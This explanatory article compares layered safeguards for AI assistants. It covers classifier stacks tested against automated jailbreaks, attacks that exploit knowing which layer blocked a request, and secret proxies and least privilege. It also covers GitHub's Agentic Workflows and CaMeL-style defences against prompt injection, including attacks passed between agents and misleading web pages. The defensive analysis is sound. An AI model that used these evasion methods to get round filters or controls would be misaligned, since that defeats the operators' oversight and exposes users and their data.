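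The reply check may be somewhat better than these figures suggest, because the study counts a harmful prompt as answered whenever the user gets a reply, even a harmless one. One of the researchers read 40 of the model's replies to harmful prompts and found that six were safe. A reply check should let such replies through. However, six of the 13 replies that Jev blocked were also safe.

For a fairer comparison, Cognetti and Krishnamachari adjusted both arrangements to refuse 4% of the harmless prompts. The model then answered 4.6% of the harmful prompts with the prompt check alone and 3.9% with a reply check added, a difference of about five prompts. This advantage disappeared when they chose the thresholds on 60% of the prompts and tested them on the rest. The best setting they found for the arrangement with both checks didn't use the reply check.

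In this study, choosing a better threshold for the first filter helped about as much as adding a second filter. That may not hold against people who disguise their requests, since none of the test prompts came from an adaptive attacker. In Anthropic's replay of real attacks, adding a classifier trained specifically to judge replies cut the attacks' success rate from 2% to 0.5%.

### A stack of seven safeguards

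Alotaibi and Ahmed tested a longer stack of seven safeguards on Vicuna-7B, an older model. They chose it because it is easy to attack, and researchers can't measure whether safeguards fail together if the safeguards rarely fail. The stack included a classifier guardrail, two probes that read the model's activations, and a filter for unlikely-looking text. An automated attack adapted to each safeguard separately and then to the whole stack, using 100 harmful requests in each of three runs.

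Without any safeguards, the attack succeeded 74% of the time. The classifier guardrail alone reduced this to 3%. Another safeguard, which alters the prompt in several ways and compares the model's answers, reduced it to 65%, and the other five made no clear difference. All seven together reduced it to 2%, which is too close to the classifier's 3% to show that the other six added anything.

Alotaibi and Ahmed then removed the classifier to see what the remaining six could do.

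| Safeguards in place | Attack success |
|---|---|
| None | 74% |
| The best of the six | 65% |
| All six, predicted from separate tests | 47% |
| All six, measured together | 57% |

The prediction counts a request as getting through only if the attack succeeded with it in all six separate tests. The prediction was probably too optimistic because the attack depends partly on luck. If one of the six attempts fails by chance, the request counts as safe, although another attempt might have worked. The researchers also tested four pairs of safeguards, and no pair did better than its stronger member alone.

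The safeguards mostly failed on the same requests. Some harmful requests were easier to get the model to answer, which accounted for 71% of the association between safeguards other than the classifier. The safeguards' similarity to each other had little to do with it. Training the model to refuse these requests might make it harder to get answers to them, but adding another kind of filter wouldn't. On Llama-2, which refuses far more readily, the attack succeeded for only about 15% of requests with no safeguards and 6% with the six-layer stack, though the separate tests had predicted 1% for the stack.

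The stack also refused more harmless requests than the separate tests suggested. Of 100 harmless requests written to resemble the harmful ones, 60 were refused by at least one safeguard when each was tested alone. The full stack refused 83, including 23 that no single safeguard had refused. The simple arithmetic for false positives assumes that filters don't change the text, but two of these safeguards change what the model receives. On a second set of 400 harmless prompts, the stack refused 398.

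Even the classifier's 3% depended on the attack. A second automated method, with a thirtieth of the search budget, got past it 19% of the time. Both language models are several years old, so the percentages are little guide to current products. The gap between separate and combined tests is more likely to apply to current products, because testing safeguards one at a time can't show how they affect each other.

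### Building a stack that gives less away

*Layered AI Defenses Have Holes* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025) reports that an attack designed for layered defences succeeded on 71% of questions about catastrophic misuse when the attacker could tell which layer had blocked an attempt, and on 33% when it had been developed on a different system. Conventional attacks never succeeded. The paper's first recommendation is to hide which layer blocked a request.

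Suppose a message has to pass two filters, and one in 100 of an attacker's variations gets past each. If the shop's refusals all look the same, the attacker has to get past both filters at once, which takes 10,000 attempts on average. If each refusal shows which filter blocked the message, the attacker can get past the first filter in about 100 attempts, keep whatever worked, and get past the second in about 100 more. This assumes the attacker can change one part of the message without spoiling the other, which won't always be possible.

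Even if every refusal uses the same wording, its timing can reveal which filter blocked the request. A filter on the prompt can refuse at once, while a filter on the reply has to wait until the model has written something. McKenzie and colleagues therefore recommend making response times consistent as well as formats. The shop would have to delay its quick refusals, and customers would get a less helpful explanation when a filter made a mistake. The shop can still record privately which filter was responsible, so that its staff can deal with complaints.

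The second recommendation is to keep the models used as filters strictly separate from models the public can use. An attacker's attempts on their own copy of a filter don't count towards any limit on the shop's accounts.

McKenzie and colleagues also advise developers to test the whole stack against attacks designed for several layers. They built their own stack, which would have looked almost perfect if they had tested it only with conventional attacks. They let it wrongly flag 15% of harmless messages, far more than a working service could accept. A stack with a tolerable false positive rate might stop fewer attacks. But they probably also used smaller models than the large AI companies do, and they trained their filters less extensively than Anthropic trained its classifiers.

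### Evidence from commercial models

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that preventing certain harms may require layers of safeguards because each one has limits. Its example combines a model trained to refuse harmful requests with input and output filters and further monitoring. It adds that there is little evidence of how well safeguards work across the many real uses of AI, and that companies differ widely in how much they disclose.

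The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) compared layered safeguards to vaccines, masks and hand-washing, which together can greatly reduce infections although none is fully effective. It added that such methods are unlikely to be enough on their own because they focus on accidents. The comparison suits secret scanners better than guardrails, because a virus doesn't deliberately look for ways around a mask as an attacker does with a guardrail.

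More recent tests suggest that some companies' stacks are now much harder to bypass than others. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes FAR.AI's tests of four leading models in July 2026. FAR.AI estimated what an attacker using its automated tools would have to spend to find a jailbreak that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field. For xAI's Grok 4.5, $58 was enough for an attack that worked in every field tested, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro took less than $300. FAR.AI found no such jailbreak for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and put the cost of finding one at more than $14,000. These figures assume an attacker who makes little effort, and FAR.AI expects skilled people to find many more jailbreaks.

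FAR.AI attributes the strongest results to more than a year of steady investment in layered defences. This is plausible, but the four products differ in their models and training as well as their filters, so the comparison doesn't show how much the layers contributed. The companies could find out by switching off one layer at a time and letting attackers adapt to the remaining ones.

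## Which control should carry which risk?

An attacker can get past keyword filters, classifiers and the model's own refusals by rewording a message until one version works. These controls are still useful against accidents and small losses, but they should not be the only protection against a serious loss. For that, the operator needs limits that work the same way whatever the attacker writes.

### Testing the rule on refunds

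Suppose the furniture shop lets its assistant pay refunds of up to £10,000 and relies on a guardrail that misses 1% of attempts to abuse this. Someone who makes a few hundred attempts will probably get paid. The shop could instead have the refund program check the shop's records before paying. The order must belong to the customer who is logged in, the warehouse must have the furniture back, and the amount can't exceed what the customer paid. A customer might still deceive the assistant, but the program won't refund a sofa that hasn't been returned.

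In its guidance on system prompt leakage, OWASP similarly advises developers not to leave permission checks to the model, because these checks must be auditable and deterministic, meaning the same request always gets the same result. In one of OWASP's examples, a bank chatbot's system prompt includes a $5,000 daily limit on customer transfers, and an attacker who learns this gets around the limit. If the payment program enforces the limit, reading the prompt does little to help an attacker exceed it.

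OWASP also recommends guardrails outside the model to check its output, and prefers them to instructions in the system prompt. This fits the rule as long as the guardrail checks content and an ordinary program checks permissions. A guardrail that uses a language model as a judge isn't deterministic in OWASP's sense, so it shouldn't decide who may see an order.

The UK National Cyber Security Centre's guidance of December 2025 reaches much the same conclusion. In it, David C compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form. Developers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the user's text separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. A language model has no such separation, so David C thinks prompt injection may never have a complete fix. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy",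 meaning that an outsider can trick it into using its privileges on their behalf. He wants designers to concentrate on safeguards that limit what the system can do and don't rely on a language model. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, he says, it may not be a good use for a language model.

Other controls can fail too. A programmer can make a mistake in the refund check, and an attacker can exploit it. But the shop can fix that mistake once and test the fix, whereas blocking one wording of an attack leaves countless others. The rule still allows filters, but the shop must ask what happens when one fails. If the failure would give a stranger the customer database, the shop needs another control as well.

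### Limits that don't depend on the wording

OWASP advises keeping the database key away from the model. The shop can do this by storing the key in a proxy, a separate program that passes requests on. When the assistant sends a request, the proxy checks that it is a permitted type, adds the key and forwards the request to the database. It also removes the key from anything the database sends back, including error messages. An attacker can still get the assistant to make a harmful request, so the proxy's rules for what to accept have to be strict.

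Short-lived tokens limit the damage if a credential leaks anyway. Suppose the proxy gets a new token every 15 minutes and the old one stops working. If thieves take 30 days on average to find a leaked token, then by the earlier formula for leaked keys they have about a one in 2,900 chance of finding it before it expires. If they take five minutes on average, the chance is 95%. Expiry helps most against old leaks, like the keys from 2022 that still worked in January 2026, because nobody has to remember to revoke anything. It does little against an attacker who already controls the program that receives each new token.

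A token can also be limited to the access a program needs for its task, a principle called least privilege. The lookup program's token, for example, might let it read order records but not change prices. The program should also return only the logged-in customer's orders, so that she can't use the shop's key to see a stranger's. It must take her identity from the login, not from the model, because she could get the model to supply someone else's identity.

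Where tasks need different levels of access, OWASP recommends separate agents, each with only the access it needs. David C cites a rule from a discussion between Baibhav Bista and Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI security. When a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. A stranger who writes a product review can't look up orders, so an assistant reading the review shouldn't be able to either.

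If the shop applied this test strictly, the assistant couldn't tell a customer whether a fault described in a review affects the sofa she ordered. The shop could have one agent summarise reviews and another look up orders, but the second agent would have to read the summary without obeying any instructions carried over from the reviews.

Limits on outgoing network traffic restrict where an agent can send data. If the shop's coding agent can connect only to a short list of addresses, planted instructions can't make it send the customer list to an unknown server. But a listed site may let the agent publish text where a stranger can read it, so the list should include as few such sites as possible.

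The shop can also require a person to approve consequential actions. But people can be careless or tired, and a convincing story may work on them as easily as on a model. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, warns that people who constantly get approval requests may start approving everything. He mentions Troy Hunt, a security researcher who fell for a phishing attack while jet-lagged.

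Approval works better when there are few actions to approve. If 2,000 of the shop's 100,000 daily messages led to an action and each check took 30 seconds, the checks would take nearly 17 hours a day. If only refunds above £500 needed approval and there were 20 a day, one person could check each one carefully. The approver should see the order, amount and recipient as the refund program recorded them, because a summary by the assistant might repeat the attacker's claims.

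### GitHub's Agentic Workflows

GitHub combined several of these limits in Agentic Workflows, whose design it described in March 2026. A team can use Agentic Workflows to have a coding agent correct documentation or write tests overnight. The agent runs inside GitHub Actions, where all the programs in a job normally share one environment, so an agent could read other programs' keys and contact any server. GitHub's *Under the hood* assumes that the agent will try to read and change things it shouldn't and will misuse the channels it is allowed to use.

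The design has three layers, and each is meant to limit the damage when something above it fails. The lowest layer runs programs in separate containers, which are isolated compartments on the same machine.

| Layer | What it controls | What it assumes about the parts above | What can defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substrate (lowest) | Separation between containers, and the routes between them | An attacker may have complete control of the agent's container | A flaw in the hardware, the operating system, the container software or one of the trusted containers |
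| Configuration | Which programs run, what they can connect to and which keys they receive | Programs may misuse the connections they have | Wrong or over-generous settings |
| Planning (highest) | The order of the stages, and what each stage may do and pass on | The agent may produce harmful output | Badly designed stages, or permissions that someone set wrongly further down |

Lower layers protect the ones above them, but not the reverse. GitHub's *Security Architecture* says that if the substrate fails, the guarantees of the layers above it may fail too. A carefully planned sequence of stages can't make up for an agent that has broken out of its container or a token with too much access.

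GitHub keeps authentication keys out of the agent's container. One proxy holds the key for the language model, and a separate gateway holds the keys for the agent's tools. GitHub warns that the model proxy doesn't check which program in the agent's container is calling it. An attacker who took over the container couldn't copy the key but could presumably still use the model through the proxy.

Keeping every other secret away from the agent is harder, because a coding agent needs the compilers and other programs on the machine. GitHub lets the agent read the machine's files and covers selected folders with empty ones. The agent might still be able to read a key in a folder that nobody thought to cover.

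The system cleans each issue or comment before the agent sees it, for example by removing links to unlisted sites and cutting off very long messages. In public repositories, it also withholds text written by anyone who isn't an owner, member or collaborator, unless the team changes this setting. This restriction is close to the test David C recommends, because it depends on who wrote the text and works even if the attack looks like an ordinary bug report.

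The agent has permission only to read from GitHub. When it wants to post a comment or propose a change, the system stores the request until the agent has finished. The request then goes through several checks:

1. A program searches the agent's files for the exact values of the workflow's known secrets and masks them. This happens even if an earlier step has failed.
2. A second AI agent, which has no permission to write, looks for leaked secrets, malicious code and breaches of policy. If it finds any, the workflow stops.
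3. Other programs apply the team's limits, such as a maximum of three proposed changes, and clean the text again. Only then does a job with the necessary write permission carry out the request.

The search for exact values is a keyword filter, and attackers at the SaTML competition beat such filters by disguising the secret. That weakness matters much less here because the agent shouldn't have the secret, so the filter mainly has to catch accidents, such as a key that another program has printed in a log. However, the program leaves the first three characters of a secret visible to help with debugging. This does little harm for a random 20-character key, since it reveals about 18 of the key's 119 bits, but "wal" would be a very useful hint for a password like "walnut22".

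The second AI agent is easier to fool, and by default it runs on the same AI engine as the first, so the two may share weaknesses. Teams can add an ordinary secret scanner at this point. In GitHub's example, TruffleHog reports only keys it has confirmed as live, so it would not report a password it cannot check. An attacker who gets past these checks can still make only the types and number of changes the team has allowed. Those could include misleading comments or many pointless proposals, which GitHub says an agent can produce without having any secrets.

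Handoffs between stages need as much care as the stages themselves. Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* reports that safeguards in Anthropic's, Google's and OpenAI's coding agents failed where a later stage relied on an earlier stage's judgement that something was safe. GitHub's design checks the agent's output again before publishing it, but GitHub's descriptions of it include no results from attacks on the complete system. They also exclude side channels, which leak information indirectly, for example through timing.

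GitHub also puts a firewall around its Copilot coding agent. It lets the agent reach GitHub and, by default, common sources of software packages. When the firewall blocks a connection, it adds a warning to the proposed change. But GitHub says it covers only processes the agent starts through its command-line tool, not MCP servers or programs that run during the team's own setup steps. It also has no effect outside the GitHub Actions environment, and GitHub warns that sophisticated attacks may bypass it. A team that connects the agent to an MCP server therefore has to restrict that server's access separately.

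### CaMeL and the separation of plans from data

GitHub's design limits what a misled agent can do. CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and others at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, tries to stop untrusted text from changing the agent's plan at all. Willison explains CaMeL in his article and admits he is positive about it partly because it builds on his own 2023 proposal.

CaMeL uses two language models. The privileged model reads only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. The quarantined model reads untrusted text and extracts information from it, but can't use any tools. Suppose a customer asks the shop's assistant to email her the delivery date of order 4417, and the date is in a note from the delivery company. The program might have three steps:

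1. Fetch the note for order 4417.
2. Ask the quarantined model for the delivery date in the note.
3. Email the date to the address on the customer's account.

If someone has planted an instruction in the note, the quarantined model may return a false date, but it can't add a fourth step because the privileged model wrote the program before anything fetched the note.

This separation isn't enough if the program also takes the email address from the note, because an attacker could then supply their own. CaMeL therefore labels every value with its source and who may read it. The interpreter that runs the program checks these labels against a policy before each tool call. If the address came from an untrusted note, the interpreter can block the email or ask the user. But someone has to write and maintain the policies, and asking the user too often causes approval fatigue.

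Researchers usually test CaMeL on AgentDojo, a set of 97 ordinary tasks in office work, banking, workplace chat and travel, with attacks planted in the data. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) says that CaMeL blocked nearly all attacks in the original evaluation, with comparable performance on the tasks. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) explains the two attacks that succeeded. In one, the user had told the agent to follow the instructions in a document, a case CaMeL doesn't try to make safe. In the other, the agent had only quoted some hotel reviews, but the benchmark counted the quotation as a successful attack.

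In later tests, *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 harmless tasks, compared with 59 for the paper's own system. The gap may partly reflect the test setup, because the researchers had an interest in the comparison and had to adapt CaMeL to run it. *MetaPermit* (2026) gives a plausible explanation for such low scores. In its tests, the programs MiniMax-M2.7 wrote usually gathered the information but stopped before doing what the user had asked. Attacks that fail because the agent has stopped working are still counted as blocked.

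How much CaMeL reduces task completion depends heavily on the model. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 112 tasks from AssetOpsBench, in which one agent directs four others. When each agent used CaMeL, the share of tasks completed fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points. For the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, it fell by 13.4 points. The researchers also had to describe in advance what each tool's output would look like, because the privileged model writes its program without seeing any tool output.

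### When one agent instructs another

Peters-Gill and colleagues also found a weakness that would affect the shop's review and order agents. Each agent may handle untrusted text safely on its own, but the first can pass some of that text to the second in a message. The second agent treats the message as a request from its user, so its privileged model reads the planted instruction and may base its plan on it.

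The multi-CaMeL paper proves that the guarantee fails in any hierarchy of two or more agents if at least one tool returns untrusted data and the agents can freely pass results to each other. Its solution is to split each message into instructions, which the receiving agent's privileged model reads, and data, which that model can refer to by name but can't read. The interpreter refuses to run a call if the instructions contain anything that came from a tool.

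They compared the arrangements on a version of AgentDojo for several agents, with 949 attacks on each model.

| Model | Attack success without CaMeL | CaMeL on each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

All the attacks that got past CaMeL on the separate agents used the weakness in those agents' messages. On AssetOpsBench, multi-CaMeL lowered the task completion rate by a further 3.2 percentage points on average, and by less than one point for the two strongest models.

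These attacks are a fixed set, and Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that GPT-5.5's score without CaMeL doesn't show that it would resist an adaptive attacker. The warning applies less to the multi-CaMeL column, because that protection depends on what the privileged model can see, which rewording an attack doesn't change. A mistake in the interpreter could still let an attack through.

The tests also ran without policies on data, so they measured only whether an attacker could change the plan. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded against CaMeL with its policy checks turned off, probably because they altered the data within a legitimate plan. With the checks on, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed far fewer tasks.

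An attacker can also influence which part of a plan the agent follows. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. The privileged model can't see the screen, so it has to plan for many possibilities. An average plan had about 40 branches, compared with four for AgentDojo. The system kept at most 57% of the strongest models' performance on OSWorld, a test of everyday computer tasks. A misleading web page couldn't add a new action, but it could make the agent take the wrong branch, for instance by passing off an advertisement as a cookie notice. Similarly, if the plan was to offer a refund whenever a delivery was late, false text in the shop's delivery note could trigger that offer.

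Another follow-up checks the plan before the agent uses any tools. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, convert the program into a map of all the paths it could take, and an automatic checker compares the map with rules such as

AG(send_money → ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted))

AG means "at every point on every path". The rule requires that whenever the program sends money, neither the recipient nor the amount comes from untrusted text. If a path breaks the rule, the checker returns that path and the privileged model tries to repair the plan. The shop could use the checker to require that every refund comes after the warehouse has confirmed the return. Because the map simplifies loops, the checker will sometimes reject a safe plan. It also can't verify that the warehouse's confirmation is true.

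Willison's *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* quotes a paper of the same name, whose designs prevent agents "from solving arbitrary tasks" in exchange for better security. This restriction would probably matter less to the furniture shop than to a company that wants a general-purpose agent, because most of the shop's customers want to track an order, change a delivery or return something. The shop's developers could write and test a fixed program for each of these tasks and let the model choose between them, which would give an attacker very few plans to exploit.

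### Matching controls to the shop's risks

Some of the shop's risks involve someone trying to get around the control, and others don't. The same secret scanner can be the main control for one risk and only a backup for another.

| Risk | Main control | Supporting control | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer commits a key by accident | Push protection | Prompt revocation, and tokens that expire | Passwords and other secrets with no recognisable form |
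| A developer pastes a key into a prompt | A scan on the developer's computer before the prompt leaves it | Narrow, short-lived tokens | Secrets the scan misses, until they expire or someone revokes them |
| A user asks the assistant for a key | Keeping the key in a proxy, outside the model's reach | An output filter for the exact key | Any requests the proxy accepts, such as looking up the user's own orders |
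| Someone plants instructions in text the assistant reads | Least privilege, with permission checks in the tools | Network limits, a prompt injection classifier, and human approval of large refunds | False information, and misuse of actions the shop allows |
| The assistant produces harmful content that involves no secret | A classifier guardrail, alongside the model's own training | Limits on accounts, and a keyword filter for known strings | Jailbreaks that a persistent person finds, and cases on which people disagree |

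In the two kinds of accident, a pattern matcher can catch most of the keys, and revocation and expiry can deal with those it misses. When a user asks for the key, the output filter is only a backup. The model should never have been given the key, so the user can't get it even if the filter fails.

Planted instructions are harder to deal with because the assistant has to read other people's text to be useful. A classifier can reduce the number of attacks that reach it, but the permission checks determine how much damage a successful attack can do. If the assistant can only read one customer's orders, an instruction in a product review can't make it reveal other customers' orders.

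Isolation doesn't help with the last risk. Suppose a customer gets the assistant to write a threatening letter to a neighbour. The reply contains no key, requires no tool and goes only to the person who asked for it. The proxy, the expiring tokens and the firewall don't prevent this even when they work perfectly, because the harm is in the text itself. A classifier has to judge that text, even though a determined person may be able to get past it.

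The shop can probably accept this risk. Most customers won't spend hours trying to make a furniture assistant misbehave, and the worst likely result is an unpleasant or embarrassing reply. The shop can reduce the risk further by answering refund questions with fixed text, so the assistant can't invent a refund policy.

A model that could help someone make a weapon could cause enormous harm, and separating it from keys and tools won't remove dangerous knowledge from its answers. The company can restrict who has access to the model, which doesn't depend on how requests are worded. If it offers the model to the public, it has to rely on training, classifiers and monitoring to stop misuse, and attackers can adapt to all of them. The risk of helping someone make a weapon is a much stronger reason to spend heavily on classifiers than the risk of leaking a database key, which a shop can keep out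 of its model's reach.
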